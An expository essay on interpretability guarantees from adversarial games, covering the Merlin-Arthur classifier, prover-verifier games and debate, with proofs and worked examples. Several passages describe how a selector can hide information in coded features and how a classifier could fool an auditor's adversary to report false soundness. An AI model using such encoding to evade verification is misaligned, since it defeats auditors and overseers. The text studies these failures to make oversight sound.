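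If the length limits allow two separate words, this selection meets all the theorem's conditions. So does the honest selection of "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good", and the objective gives both selections the same score. Wäldchen and colleagues do not claim that selectors are very likely to find such a code in practice. Such a code can exist wherever one part of an input reverses the meaning of another, as is common in text, so a proof of informativeness has to rule it out.

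The adversary fails here because it receives only the words the selector didn't take. An opponent that could choose any words from the review would break the code. It would show the classifier "The" and "good" from the first review, and the classifier would answer "unfavourable". The same method works on all four reviews.

### A selector that argues for the wrong class

*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses an opponent of this kind in a game with three players for each class. For the favourable class, one selector takes favourable reviews and picks words that make them look favourable. A second selector takes unfavourable reviews but also picks words that make them look favourable. A discriminator sees only the selected words and judges which kind of review they came from. The first selector tries to help the discriminator,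 and the second tries to fool it. Three more players do the same for the unfavourable class.

A code based on punctuation does not work in this game, because if the first selector shows a comma to signal a favourable review, the second can show a comma from an unfavourable one.

Chang and colleagues work out the best strategies for a simplified case, in which a review is a set of words. Let $p_i$ be the share of favourable reviews in which the first selector shows word $i$, and let $Q_i$ be the share of unfavourable reviews that contain the word. The second selector's best response is to show it in a share

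$$q_i = \min\{p_i,\, Q_i\}$$

of unfavourable reviews. In other words, it copies the first selector as far as the available words allow. Suppose that commas occur in 90% of reviews in both classes, and "refreshing" in 30% of favourable and 10% of unfavourable ones. However often the first selector shows commas, the second can match it, and the discriminator learns nothing. But if the first selector shows "refreshing" in all 30%, the second can manage only 10%. With balanced classes, three quarters of the reviews that show the word are then favourable, which is exactly the word's precision.

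The first selector should therefore choose words that are more common in its own class. Under a limit on length, and some further technical assumptions, the best set of words $I$ maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(X_I \mid \text{favourable})}{P(X_I)}\right]$$

averaged over favourable reviews, where $X_I$ records which of the words in $I$ a review contains. This is the favourable class's part of the mutual information between those words and the class. (The theorem also allows other functions in place of the logarithm, and the experiments use one of those.)

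Wäldchen and colleagues identify three restrictions on this result. The theorem assumes that words occur independently within each class, which is unrealistic for text. If they did, one could model the data distribution directly and would not need a game. The theorem also assumes that the selectors choose each word separately, although the networks in the experiments use context. The four film reviews violate the first assumption. They also show why the second matters, because no single word in them is informative but "not bad" determines the class. Finally, the theorem applies only to players with optimal strategies. Trained networks always play imperfectly, and the theorem gives no number for how informative their features are.

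In the experiments, the words selected by the game agreed with human annotations more than those selected by the cooperative method or a third method on five of six aspects of beer and hotel reviews. The exception was beer aroma, where 50.3% of the game's selected words matched the annotations, against 70.5% for the cooperative method. Chang and colleagues suggest this happened because the annotated passages about aroma often mix praise and criticism.

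They also showed crowd workers the words that the opposing selectors had chosen from beer reviews. The workers guessed the wrong sentiment from these words 59% to 69% of the time, depending on the aspect. They were warned that the blocked-out text might contain a "not", but had to guess even if they had no idea.

### Equilibria without errors

The opposing selector resembles the dishonest party in an *interactive proof*, a concept from complexity theory. In such a proof, a powerful *prover* that may be dishonest tries to convince a trusted *verifier* with limited computing power that the answer to some question is yes. The verifier is *complete* if some prover can convince it whenever the answer is yes, and *sound* if no prover can convince it when the answer is no.

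In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) study when two networks will learn to behave this way. Their verifier tries to answer correctly, while a single prover always argues for yes, so the prover is helpful when the correct answer is yes and deceptive when it is no. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player has a reason to change, given the order in which they choose. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the input.

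Most versions of the game have useless equilibria. A verifier that sees the input before choosing its strategy can choose to always answer yes or always answer no, whichever is right for that input, and learns nothing about checking proofs. If the prover commits to a strategy first, it does best by sending uninformative messages, because the verifier would use any information against it. If both commit at the same time and see the input afterwards, every complete and sound pair of strategies is an equilibrium, but so is a pair in which the verifier ignores the prover.

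The best results come when the verifier commits first and sees the input later. The equilibria are then exactly the complete and sound pairs. A verifier that commits first has to prepare for whatever the prover might do, so it cannot rely on a code.

Computing this kind of equilibrium takes a lot of computation, so the experiments used the simultaneous game. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether a plus sign in a 10×10 image was red or blue, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, or of the most convincing patch if the colour was wrong. To test the result, Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and trained the prover further to deceive it. The prover never succeeded, but about 1% of attempts worked when they optimized the messages directly. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false message.

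The theorem assumes that an error-free verifier exists. Wäldchen and colleagues object that for many classification problems there is no such verifier when the evidence must be small. Some photographs contain no 50-pixel patch that is enough to determine the class, and the theorem does not apply to a verifier that errs on 3% of inputs.

It also concerns the verifier's answers and establishes little about the evidence behind them. If a verifier saw only a selected feature, perfect soundness would imply that every feature it accepts has a precision of 1, since a prover could otherwise find the same feature in an input of the wrong class and send it to the verifier. But in the theorem's setting the verifier receives the input as well as the message, so this argument does not apply.

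Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that the match between equilibria and valid proofs also depends on tight restrictions on the players' strategies. Under looser restrictions, a pair of strategies may be an equilibrium without being a valid proof system, or the reverse. They restore the match by making the losses depend on the worst error on any input instead of the average error. Their verifier can only accept or reject, which is enough for a yes-or-no claim such as "this program meets its specification". A classifier that must choose between boats and islands needs another way to reject bad evidence, because rejecting evidence for a boat would otherwise mean answering "island".

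### A debate that the classifier cannot lose

Wäldchen and colleagues name their players after characters in the legend of King Arthur. Arthur is the classifier that sees only selected features, Merlin is the selector that helps him, and Morgana is the selector that tries to mislead him. If Arthur can compare Merlin's feature with Morgana's, uninformative features can be enough for him to classify correctly. Debate, a method that Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, allows this kind of comparison because two AI systems argue for different answers before the same judge.

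Suppose each input is a pair of neighbouring numbers on a clock with six hours. The pairs 1–2, 3–4 and 5–6 belong to class A, and the pairs 2–3, 4–5 and 6–1 belong to class B. A feature is one of the two numbers. Every number occurs in one pair of each class, so every feature has a precision of 0.5 and provides 0 bits of information about the class.

Merlin always shows the earlier number, which is 3 for the pair 3–4 and 6 for the pair 6–1. If Morgana shows the other number, Arthur knows both and can identify the pair. If she shows the same number or nothing at all, Arthur assumes that the number he sees is the earlier one. He is right every time, and Morgana can do nothing about it. (The original example arranges the pairs along a line, where the numbers at the two ends occur in only one pair each and so are informative. Closing the line into a ring removes this exception.)

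The scheme fails if Arthur has to judge each feature alone, because Morgana can then fool him on every input. Given the pair 3–4, for example, she shows 4, and Arthur takes it for the start of 4–5 and answers B.

Arthur and Merlin can limit the error rate to one third. Arthur could read 2 and 3 as signs of class A, read 5 and 6 as signs of class B, and refuse to answer when he sees 1 or 4. Merlin then fails on one pair in three in each class, and Morgana succeeds on those same pairs. Wäldchen and colleagues also find a best error rate of one third for their version. This rate is surprisingly low for features that provide no information, and the reason is asymmetric feature correlation. The numbers 2 and 3 belong to different pairs in class A but to the same pair in class B, so Morgana can misuse them on only one input. Any bound on informativeness has to allow for this effect.

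### Why Arthur must be able to answer "don't know"

In the example of the boats and islands, Merlin shows Arthur sea for boats and sky for islands. Morgana can take a photograph of a boat and show Arthur its sky, and he will answer "island". Arthur can protect himself only by answering "don't know" to plain sea and plain sky, and because he cannot tell who sent a feature, he must give the same answer when Merlin shows them. Merlin's code then no longer works, so he has to find a feature that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as the hull of a boat.

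Without the option to say "don't know", Morgana could fool any classifier. She could show an empty feature, which every input contains, and whichever class Arthur named would be wrong for every input in the other class. The discriminators in the game of Chang and colleagues have an equivalent option, because each can reject the evidence for its own class. Wäldchen and colleagues merge these discriminators into a single Arthur, who chooses between the classes and "don't know", and use one Merlin and one Morgana for all classes. Anil and colleagues go further and use a single prover that argues for a randomly chosen class, but with ten classes, only one in ten of its messages would support the right class.

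Arthur is not penalized for answering "don't know" when the feature comes from Morgana, but the same answer counts as an error when the feature comes from Merlin, so he gains nothing by always refusing to answer. He also must not know which of them sent a feature, because he could then refuse everything from Morgana without penalty and keep reading Merlin's code.

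## The Merlin-Arthur theorem: a bound from two error rates

If Merlin's features are informative, Arthur can recognize the class from them, and Morgana has few features that could mislead him. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a converse. If Arthur does well on Merlin's features and Morgana rarely fools him, then Merlin's features have a high average precision, provided that two constants describing the data and the players are not too unfavourable. Chang and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion assuming optimal players and independent words. The new theorem needs neither assumption and gives a numerical bound.

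### Completeness and soundness

Call the two classes 1 and −1, and let $c(x)$ be the class of an input $x$. Merlin ($M$) and Morgana ($\widehat{M}$) each pick one feature from every input. Arthur ($A$) receives a single feature without knowing who sent it, and answers 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means "don't know". Two error rates describe how well he does:

$$\varepsilon_c = \max_{l \in \{-1,1\}} \mathbb{P}\big[A(M(x)) \neq l \,\big|\, c(x) = l\big] \qquad\qquad \varepsilon_s = \max_{l \in \{-1,1\}} \mathbb{P}\big[A(\widehat{M}(x)) = -l \,\big|\, c(x) = l\big]$$

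The *completeness error* $\varepsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails to name the right class when Merlin picks the feature. The *soundness error* $\varepsilon_s$ is how often he names the wrong class when Morgana picks it. An answer of "don't know" therefore counts as an error with Merlin but not with Morgana.

Both formulas take the larger of the two classes' error rates, because an average over all inputs could be low even when Arthur is wrong about every input in one class. Suppose 90% of photographs show islands and the rest show boats, Merlin always sends an empty feature, and Arthur always answers "island". Over the whole collection, he is wrong 10% of the time with either selector. But he is wrong about every boat, so $\varepsilon_c$ and $\varepsilon_s$ are both 100%.

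A low soundness error is desirable in any classifier that must handle partly hidden objects. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that hiding parts of an object should not convince a classifier that the object belongs to another class. Even when the whole object is hidden, the right answer is "don't know".

The names Merlin and Arthur come from complexity theory, where László Babai introduced Arthur–Merlin protocols in 1985. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* (2026) gives the usual thresholds. When the right answer is yes, some prover can convince Arthur with probability at least 2/3, and when it is no, no prover can do so with probability above 1/3. These probabilities come from Arthur's own coin tosses and hold for every input, so repeating the protocol with fresh tosses can make errors arbitrarily rare. The classifier's error rates are instead averages over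 inputs, and repetition doesn't reduce them because Arthur will misjudge the same feature every time.

### Putting numbers on the boat code

The two error rates put numbers on Morgana's defeat of the sea-and-sky code. Suppose that every photograph contains both sea and sky.

| What the players do | $\varepsilon_c$ | $\varepsilon_s$ |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin uses the code and Arthur trusts it | 0% | 100% |
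| Arthur answers "don't know" to sea and sky | 100% | 0% |
| Arthur trusts sea but not sky | 100% | 100% |
| Merlin shows hulls and palm trees instead | 10% | 10% |

Refusing to answer only moves Arthur's errors from Morgana's features to Merlin's. Arthur does even worse if he trusts only the sea, because he then fails on every island when Merlin shows him sky and calls every island a boat when Morgana shows him sea.

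Arthur could also trust the code at random, with probability $q$. His completeness error would then be $1-q$ and his soundness error $q$, which always add up to 1. No choice of $q$ makes both errors small, so Merlin has to change his strategy.

The last row assumes that a hull is visible in 90% of boat pictures and 10% of island pictures (perhaps from a wreck on the beach), and that a palm tree is visible in 90% of island pictures and 10% of boat pictures. Morgana can now fool Arthur only when the picture contains the wrong object.

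Nothing guarantees that training will find features as informative as hulls and palm trees. Wäldchen and colleagues describe their approach as typical of deep learning, in that it relies on a heuristic and verifies success afterwards. They avoid the hardness results for finding small explanations because they promise only to recognize from the error rates whether training has found good features, not to find them efficiently.

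### A Morgana who misses nothing

Their simpler theorem assumes that Morgana is perfect, so that she fools Arthur whenever an input contains any feature that would do it. It combines both kinds of failure into one rate. Arthur fails on an input if Merlin does not get the right class out of him, or if Morgana gets the wrong one. For a given Merlin, let

$$\varepsilon_M = \min_{A}\,\max_{\widehat{M}}\; \mathbb{P}\big[A(M(x)) \neq c(x) \;\text{ or }\; A(\widehat{M}(x)) = -c(x)\big]$$

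be the failure rate of the best possible Arthur against the best possible Morgana. The *min-max theorem* states that there is a subset $D'$ of the data, containing at least a share $1-\varepsilon_M$ of it, on which Merlin's features have an average precision of exactly 1. Anyone who knows that an input belongs to $D'$ and contains one of these features also knows its class.

The proof starts with the best Arthur and a perfect Morgana and removes every input on which Arthur fails, leaving $D'$. Suppose $x$ and $y$ are any two remaining inputs, and $x$ contains the feature $M(y)$ that Merlin picks from $y$. Arthur answers $c(y)$ to this feature, since otherwise $y$ would have been removed. If $x$ belonged to the other class, Morgana could pick the same feature from $x$, Arthur would again answer $c(y)$, which would be wrong, and $x$ would have been removed too. So $x$ and $y$ have the same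 class.

The argument does not require the best possible Arthur. With any other Arthur, the same steps give a subset that leaves out only the inputs on which he fails. Merlin's strategy can also be arbitrary. Only Morgana has to be perfect, which is possible for small tables because a program can try every choice of columns on every person. A census table with 14 columns has 3,432 choices of exactly seven columns and 9,908 choices of at most seven.

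### Fish and fruit

It would be simpler to have a statement about all the data, such as an average precision of at least $1-\varepsilon_M$. Wäldchen and colleagues show with a set of 14 pictures that this is false:

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Six pictures | one fish each, all different | one fruit each, all different |
| One picture | all six fruits | all six fish |

Merlin shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B wherever he can, and Arthur picks the class accordingly. They fail only on the two crowded pictures, which are also the only ones where Morgana can fool Arthur, so the failure rate is 2/14, or 1/7. On the other 12 pictures, a fish always means A and a fruit always means B, as the theorem requires.

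But each fish appears in exactly two of the 14 pictures, once alone in class A and once in a group in class B, so its precision is 0.5. Every fruit also has a precision of 0.5. The average precision is therefore 0.5 instead of 6/7, and the features provide 0 bits of information about the class. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the failure rate would fall to 1% while the precision stayed at 0.5.

The two crowded pictures are a small share of the data, but they contain half of all occurrences of a fish or fruit. Leaving them out raises the precision of every feature from 0.5 to 1. *Interactive Classification 3*, an informal account of the theory, notes that the min-max theorem avoids the problem by switching to the smaller set, and that a bound without this restriction must include the asymmetric feature correlation explicitly.

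Because of the restriction, anyone who wants an explanation of a new input would have to know whether it belongs to $D'$, and Arthur's answers may not reveal this. For example, the picture of six fish contains only fish, so every feature in it leads Arthur to the same confident and wrong answer.

### A bound on all the data

The main theorem covers the whole dataset and allows all three players to be imperfect:

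$$\Pr(M) \;\geq\; 1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{\frac{\kappa}{\alpha}\,\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}\,\frac{\varepsilon_s}{B}}$$

The class imbalance, $B$, is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. The asymmetric feature correlation, $\kappa$, measures how much more a set of features can be concentrated in the same few inputs in one class than in the other. The relative success rate, $\alpha$, compares Morgana's success rate with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses.

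In the fish and fruit example, $\kappa$ is 6 because six fish spread across six pictures in class A appear together in one picture in class B. Both error rates are 1/7, and $\alpha$ and $B$ are 1. The formula gives a correct lower bound of 0.36 on the average precision, which is actually 0.5. With more kinds of fish and fruit, the bound approaches 0.5, so no better formula of this type could rule out the example.

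### The proof, from a set of features to single ones

The proof takes each class in turn. For the boats, it first sets aside those on which Merlin fails. These are at most a share $\varepsilon_c$ of the boats, and the proof assigns their features a precision of zero, which is why the bound subtracts $\varepsilon_c$.

Next, let $F$ be the set of all features with which Merlin convinces Arthur that a boat is a boat. At least a share $1-\varepsilon_c$ of boats contain a feature from $F$, because Merlin found one there. Suppose for now that Morgana is perfect. Then at most a share $\varepsilon_s$ of islands contain a feature from $F$, because on each of those islands she could show it to Arthur and he would answer "boat". The set as a whole is therefore much more common among boats than among islands:

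$$\frac{\mathbb{P}[\text{island contains some feature in } F]}{\mathbb{P}[\text{boat contains some feature in } F]} \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c}$$

This need not be true of the individual features in $F$, as the fish demonstrated. The constant $\kappa$ limits the difference. Draw a random boat that contains something from $F$, and let $z$ be the feature Merlin picks from it (or any feature from $F$, if he fails there). Then by the definition of $\kappa$,

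$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\frac{\mathbb{P}[\text{island contains } z]}{\mathbb{P}[\text{boat contains } z]}\right] \;\leq\; \kappa\,\frac{\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c}$$

It remains to turn these ratios into precisions. With equally large classes, a feature with ratio $r$ has a share $r/(1+r)$ of islands among the inputs that contain it, which is its shortfall from perfect precision. The function $r/(1+r)$ is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average shortfall is at most the function's value at the average ratio. Inserting the bound above gives

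$$\frac{\kappa\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+\kappa\,\varepsilon_s}$$

and subtracting this as well as $\varepsilon_c$ from 1 gives the theorem for balanced classes and a perfect Morgana.

An imperfect Morgana may overlook some of the islands that contain a hull, so $\varepsilon_s$ can be smaller than the share of such islands. By the definition of $\alpha$, however, Morgana succeeds on islands that contain a feature from $F$ at least $\alpha$ times as often as Merlin does on boats that contain one. Suppose Merlin uses every hull he could, while Morgana misses half of hers. If she fools Arthur on 5% of islands, then 10% of islands may contain a hull. Dividing $\varepsilon_s$ by $\alpha = 0.5$ gives this 10%, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. Morgana doesn't have to find any feature that Merlin would not use.

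If the classes differ in size, each ratio must be multiplied by the size of the other class divided by the size of the feature's own class. These factors cancel in the numerator when the proof averages over both classes, leaving only the $B$ in the denominator.

### When both error rates are 10%

Suppose that both error rates are 0.1 and that all three constants are 1. Then

$$\Pr(M) \;\geq\; 1 - 0.1 - \frac{0.1}{0.9 + 0.1} = 0.8$$

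With balanced classes, an average precision of 0.8 guarantees 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. If both error rates equal $\varepsilon$ and the constants are 1, the bound on precision simplifies to $1-2\varepsilon$. Error rates of 5% then guarantee a precision of 0.9 and 0.53 bits, while rates of 25% guarantee only a precision of 0.5, which is 0 bits.

The hulls and palm trees show how close the bound is to the true value. Suppose there are 500 boats and 500 islands, where 450 boats and 50 islands have only a hull, and the other 50 boats and 450 islands have only a palm tree. On the 50 boats without a hull, Merlin shows the palm tree, and Arthur wrongly answers "island". Each class has only one convincing feature, so the proof's step from the set of features to its members doesn't weaken the bound, and $\kappa = 1$ is enough. Morgana finds every hull and every palm tree she can use, so $\alpha$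 is also 1.

Merlin's features have a precision of 0.9 on 90% of the photographs and 0.1 on the rest, which gives an average of 0.82. The bound of 0.8 is slightly lower, mainly because it counts the failures as zero. The difference is larger in bits. A feature with a precision of 0.1, such as a palm tree on a boat, points to the wrong class but is as informative as one with a precision of 0.9. Both leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the class, so the features provide 0.53 bits, nearly twice the guaranteed amount.

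Class imbalance can reduce the guaranteed information to zero while hardly changing the guaranteed precision. If 90% of photographs show islands, then $B$ is 9, and error rates of 10% still guarantee a precision of 0.79. But the class has only 0.47 bits of entropy before any feature is seen, and a precision of 0.79 is compatible with 0.74 bits of remaining uncertainty.

The formula doesn't reward encoding. For example, the sea-and-sky code has a completeness error of 0 and a soundness error of 1, so its bound is 0.5, which is exactly the average precision of sea and sky.

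### Where the unknown distribution went

The theorem uses a count for a set of features, because the count for a single feature fails when features are large. The exact pixels of one hull may occur in only one photograph, but hundreds of photographs contain some member of the set of features that Arthur accepts as hulls. Nobody has to list the members of this set, because Arthur recognizes them and Merlin and Morgana search for them. Their success rates are averages over inputs, so a test set can estimate them without a model of the data distribution.

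The test set cannot justify the step from a set of features to its individual members, because that step depends on how features occur together in each class under the unknown distribution. The theorem represents this dependence with $\kappa$, and $\alpha$ accounts for whether Morgana has found everything she could have. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, which presents a later version of the classifier that works with concepts instead of pixels, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that neither constant can in general be estimated from data. They use the theory to motivate their method and do not calculate the bound in their experiments.

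Wäldchen and colleagues write that their bound removes the need to trust a model of the data distribution, and it is true that nobody has to build one. An explanation based on a generative model requires the model to be right about every feature it completes, whereas the theorem requires only that one number describing the data is not too large. That requirement is still an assumption about the distribution, so "0.28 bits" is only part of the claim unless a value for $\kappa/\alpha$ is given with it.

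### What the guarantee covers

The theorem applies to two classes. When there are more, Turan and colleagues compare each class with all the others, which gives one bound per class but no guarantee about Arthur's final choice among them. These comparisons also become severely imbalanced as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 equally common classes, whether a photograph belongs to a particular one has an entropy of only 0.011 bits. The average precision must be above 0.999 to guarantee any information about it, so even with $\kappa$ and $\alpha$ equal to 1, two equal error rates would have to be below about 0.05%.

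Labels must also be deterministic, so that each input has exactly one class. Real data can violate this, though perhaps only slightly. In census data used to predict income, 0.6% of the records match another record in everything except income. Turan and colleagues explain that without this assumption, low precision could be due to noise in the labels instead of a poor choice of features.

The training algorithm of Wäldchen and colleagues gives both selectors the correct class along with the input. The theorem allows this because a deterministic class is a function of the input. But the class of a new photograph is unknown, so Merlin can't be given it. One solution is to have him argue for each class in turn and see which argument Arthur accepts. If Morgana is just Merlin instructed to argue for the wrong class, then Arthur accepts the right argument and rejects the wrong one for at least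 a fraction $1-\varepsilon_c-\varepsilon_s$ of the inputs in each class, which is 80% when both errors are 10%.

According to the paper's abstract, the bounds concern the information between features and "the classification decision", but the formulas use the true class. Anchors, by contrast, predict the model's label and may be uninformative about the true class. In the Merlin-Arthur classifier, the link between the feature and the decision needs no proof, because Arthur sees only the feature.

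This advantage requires an Arthur built for the game. In *Lecture 13*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, Zhao and Kang (2026) call it the core requirement that Arthur "must be trained to be sound". An ordinary network that sorts photographs into boats and islands cannot answer "don't know", so an empty feature would fool it on a whole class, and the bound would be 0.5 at best. Deiseroth and colleagues also train Arthur for the game in their version for language models.

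One could train a new Arthur on the labels that an existing model assigns. The theorem would then guarantee that Merlin's features are informative about those labels, but not that the model uses those features. In the earlier example of two bits that are always equal, the second bit has a precision of 1 for the output of a model that never reads it. Merlin could show that bit every time, and Morgana could not use it to fool Arthur.

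Zhao and Kang also describe the boat as a "true causal" feature and the sea as a spurious one. The theorem doesn't distinguish between causal and spurious features. Sea is a bad feature in the example because it is equally common in both classes. If the data showed sea around nearly every boat and hardly any island, Merlin could use it and the guarantee would hold. Wäldchen and colleagues mention that water is a strong predictor of boats in PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of photographs, although it shouldn't be one in the world at large.

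A version of the theorem covers such biased data. If the share of boats among photographs with a certain feature differs by $d$ between the dataset and the real world, the feature's guaranteed precision in the real world is lower by $d$. So if a selected feature makes no sense to an expert, either it is informative anyway or the dataset misrepresents it.

### Do unnatural inputs weaken the guarantee?

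In practice, Arthur is a neural network, and a network for images needs a value for every pixel. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore fill the hidden pixels with a fixed or random value, which produces the kind of off-distribution images that a ResNet classified as crossword puzzles. Merlin works on complete photographs, but Arthur receives these filled-in images. They say their classifier is immune to manipulation through such inputs because it "only takes on-manifold inputs", meaning inputs that resemble the real data, but taken literally, that description fits only Merlin.

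Their fuller argument is better. Precision is calculated only over real inputs that contain the feature, so it doesn't involve filled-in pixels. The proof treats Arthur as a table that assigns an answer to each feature, and it holds for every such table, however strange the images given to the network to produce those answers.

Suppose the network answers "boat" whenever the visible pixels form a triangle. Merlin could exploit this by cutting triangles out of images of boats, regardless of what the triangles contain. But Morgana can also cut triangles out of images of islands, which raises the soundness error to 100% and leaves the bound true but useless.

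Wäldchen and colleagues consider manipulation that hides a model's bias by changing only its outputs on artificial samples. This works on LIME and SHAP because they build explanations directly from those outputs. The Merlin-Arthur classifier uses Arthur's answers to masked images only to measure how features are distributed over real images. If Arthur gives Merlin more wrong answers on masked images, $\varepsilon_c$ rises and the guaranteed precision falls.

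The argument requires that Arthur's answer depend only on the feature, which excludes some ways of filling in the hidden part. A blurred copy of the hidden region would show Arthur more than Merlin's feature, and he could recognize a boat from the blur. Random values cause a smaller problem, because Arthur may give different answers to the same feature, while the theorem assumes a fixed one. Using the same random pattern for every image would solve this.

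A more serious weakness is that the argument relies on Morgana catching the quirk. Wäldchen and colleagues argue that any unusual behaviour of Arthur's either occurs only on features that no real input contains, where it does no harm, or can be exploited by Morgana. They conclude that if she cannot exploit it, the features must be informative. This follows from the proof if Morgana is perfect, but a real Morgana may fail to exploit the behaviour simply because she never finds it.

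This could easily happen with masked images. Suppose Merlin's masks tend to be compact and Morgana's scattered, because the two are different programs. Arthur could learn to answer "don't know" to scattered masks and to read compact patches of sea and sky as a code for the class. The measured soundness error would be close to zero, even though every feature had a precision of 0.5. The theorem would still hold, because a Morgana who fails to copy compact patches has an $\alpha$ near zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. But $\alpha$ is not measured, and anyone who assumed it was 1 would report nearly a full bit of information.

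This possibility affects a use that Wäldchen and colleagues propose for the method. Regulators could require commercial classifiers, for example in hiring, to have high completeness and soundness. An auditor would check soundness with their own Morgana, and could then inspect Merlin's features for attributes such as race or sex. Wäldchen and colleagues note that this requires the auditor's Morgana to be as powerful as the company's Merlin. She should also be able to produce masks that look like his, since an Arthur who can tell them apart can refuse to classify hers. Running the company's own Merlin with the wrong class as his target would remove most differences in style, but it would not show that he searches as hard for a hull in an image of an island as he does in an image of a boat.

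## How loose the bound can be: sample size and two unmeasured constants

A test set is enough to measure the theorem's two error rates, but not $\kappa$ and $\alpha$. Depending on the values of these two constants, error rates of 10% can guarantee 0.28 bits of information about the class or none.

### κ for fish and fruit

Asymmetric feature correlation compares how crowded a set of features is in the two classes. Take any set $F$ of features, and let $F^*$ be the inputs that contain at least one of them. For a feature $z$ in $F$, Wäldchen and colleagues divide its share of these inputs in the other class by its share in class $l$:

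$$\kappa_l(z,F) = \frac{\mathbb{P}_{x}[\,z \subseteq x \mid x \in F^*,\; c(x) = -l\,]}{\mathbb{P}_{x}[\,z \subseteq x \mid x \in F^*,\; c(x) = l\,]}$$

We then draw inputs of class $l$ from $F^*$, take the highest feature ratio in each input, and average these ratios. The constant $\kappa$ is the largest average that any set $F$ produces in either class. It is at least 1 because a set with a single feature gives exactly 1.

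If $F$ is the six fish from the previous section's 14 pictures, each fish appears in one of the six class A pictures in $F^*$ and in the only class B picture. The ratio is therefore 6, and no other set gives a higher one, so $\kappa = 6$.

With $n$ kinds of fish and $n$ kinds of fruit, both error rates are $1/(n+1)$ and $\kappa = n$. The theorem then gives

$$1 - \frac{1}{n+1} - \frac{\frac{n}{n+1}}{\frac{n}{n+1} + \frac{n}{n+1}} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{n+1}$$

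The bound is therefore below the true precision of 0.5 by only $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.14 for 6 kinds and 0.01 for 99.

The bound is loose for other datasets even when all the constants are known. In the example with neighbouring numbers on a clock, $\kappa$ is 2 and the best error rates are one third. The bound is then 1/6, but the true precision is again 0.5.

Some of the looseness is avoidable, because the theorem uses the worse class's error rates for both classes even though its proof treats each class separately. Suppose the classes are balanced, the constants are 1 and both soundness errors are 5%, while Arthur fails on 5% of Merlin's boats and 35% of his islands. The theorem as stated guarantees a precision of 0.58, or 0.02 bits. Applying the proof to each class gives 0.90 for boats and 0.58 for islands. Their average is 0.74, which guarantees 0.17 bits without any new assumption.

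### How quickly the guarantee disappears

The two constants enter the formula only through their ratio, $\kappa/\alpha$. For balanced classes, the guaranteed information in bits is:

| Both error rates | $\kappa/\alpha = 1$ | $\kappa/\alpha = 2$ | $\kappa/\alpha = 6$ | Zero bits from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0 | 6 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 15.5 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 95 |

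The last column is the ratio at which the guaranteed precision falls to one half. Solving the theorem's formula for it gives

$$\frac{\kappa}{\alpha} = \frac{\left(\tfrac12 - \varepsilon_c\right)(1-\varepsilon_c)}{\varepsilon_s\left(\tfrac12 + \varepsilon_c\right)}$$

This threshold depends only on measured quantities, so anyone who publishes error rates could publish it too. Readers could then judge whether a ratio of 6 or 95 is plausible for the data, which is more useful than asking whether the ratio is exactly 1.

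A classifier with 1% errors can have a ratio $\kappa/\alpha$ about 16 times as large as one with 10% errors and still get the same guarantee. The soundness error matters most when this ratio is high, because the formula multiplies the soundness error, but not the completeness error, by the ratio.

### The provable ceiling on κ

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that $\kappa$ is at most the largest number of features that any single input contains. The proof weights each feature in $F$ by the share of inputs in class $l$ where it has the highest ratio. Those inputs all contain the feature, so its weight is at most the share of inputs in class $l$ that contain it. When the ratios are averaged with these weights, each feature in an input of the other class contributes at most 1, so the total for that input is at most the number of features it contains. The fish and fruit example reaches this maximum,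 because the crowded picture contains six fish and $\kappa$ is 6.

For real images, the ceiling is too high to be of much use. If the features are patches of one fixed shape and size, a 28×28 image contains about 784 of them, one per pixel. With $\kappa = 784$, perfect completeness, balanced classes and $\alpha = 1$, the guaranteed precision is $1/(1 + 784\,\varepsilon_s)$. For this to reach 0.9, the soundness error must be below 0.00014, or about one input in 7,000. Confirming a rate this low in one class with 95% confidence would take about 21,000 test images with no errors, but the standard test set of handwritten digits has only about 1,000 images per digit.

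When a selector may pick any set of pixels, the ceiling on $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the number of pixels. A 28×28 image contains more than $10^{39}$ sets of 20 pixels, and $2^{784}$ sets of any size. The true value of $\kappa$ may not be much lower than the ceiling. Suppose one class consists of every image with exactly half of its pixels red, and the other contains an image that is entirely red. Let each feature be the complete set of red pixels in one image of the first class. Each image in that class then contains exactly one feature, while the all-red image contains them all. For images of 20 pixels, $\kappa$ is 184,756.

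Features that combine several concepts have the same problem. Turan and colleagues let Merlin send a set of concepts, such as "small" and "metal", and argue that $\kappa$ is at most the number of active concepts in an input. This seems to be a mistake, because the proof counts possible features, and each *set* of concepts is a feature. An input with 32 active concepts contains more than four billion such sets. Suppose six pictures in class A each show a different pair out of four objects, and one picture in class B shows all four. If Merlin sends pairs, $\kappa$ is at least 6, although no picture has more than four active concepts.

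### α and the problem of finding the right pixels

The relative success rate compares the two selectors on inputs where the task is possible. Let $F_l^*$ now be the inputs that contain at least one of the features with which Merlin convinces Arthur of class $l$. Then

$$\alpha = \min_{l \in \{-1,1\}} \frac{\mathbb{P}_x\big[A(\widehat{M}(x)) = l \,\big|\, x \in F_l^*,\; c(x) = -l\big]}{\mathbb{P}_x\big[A(M(x)) = l \,\big|\, x \in F_l^*,\; c(x) = l\big]}$$

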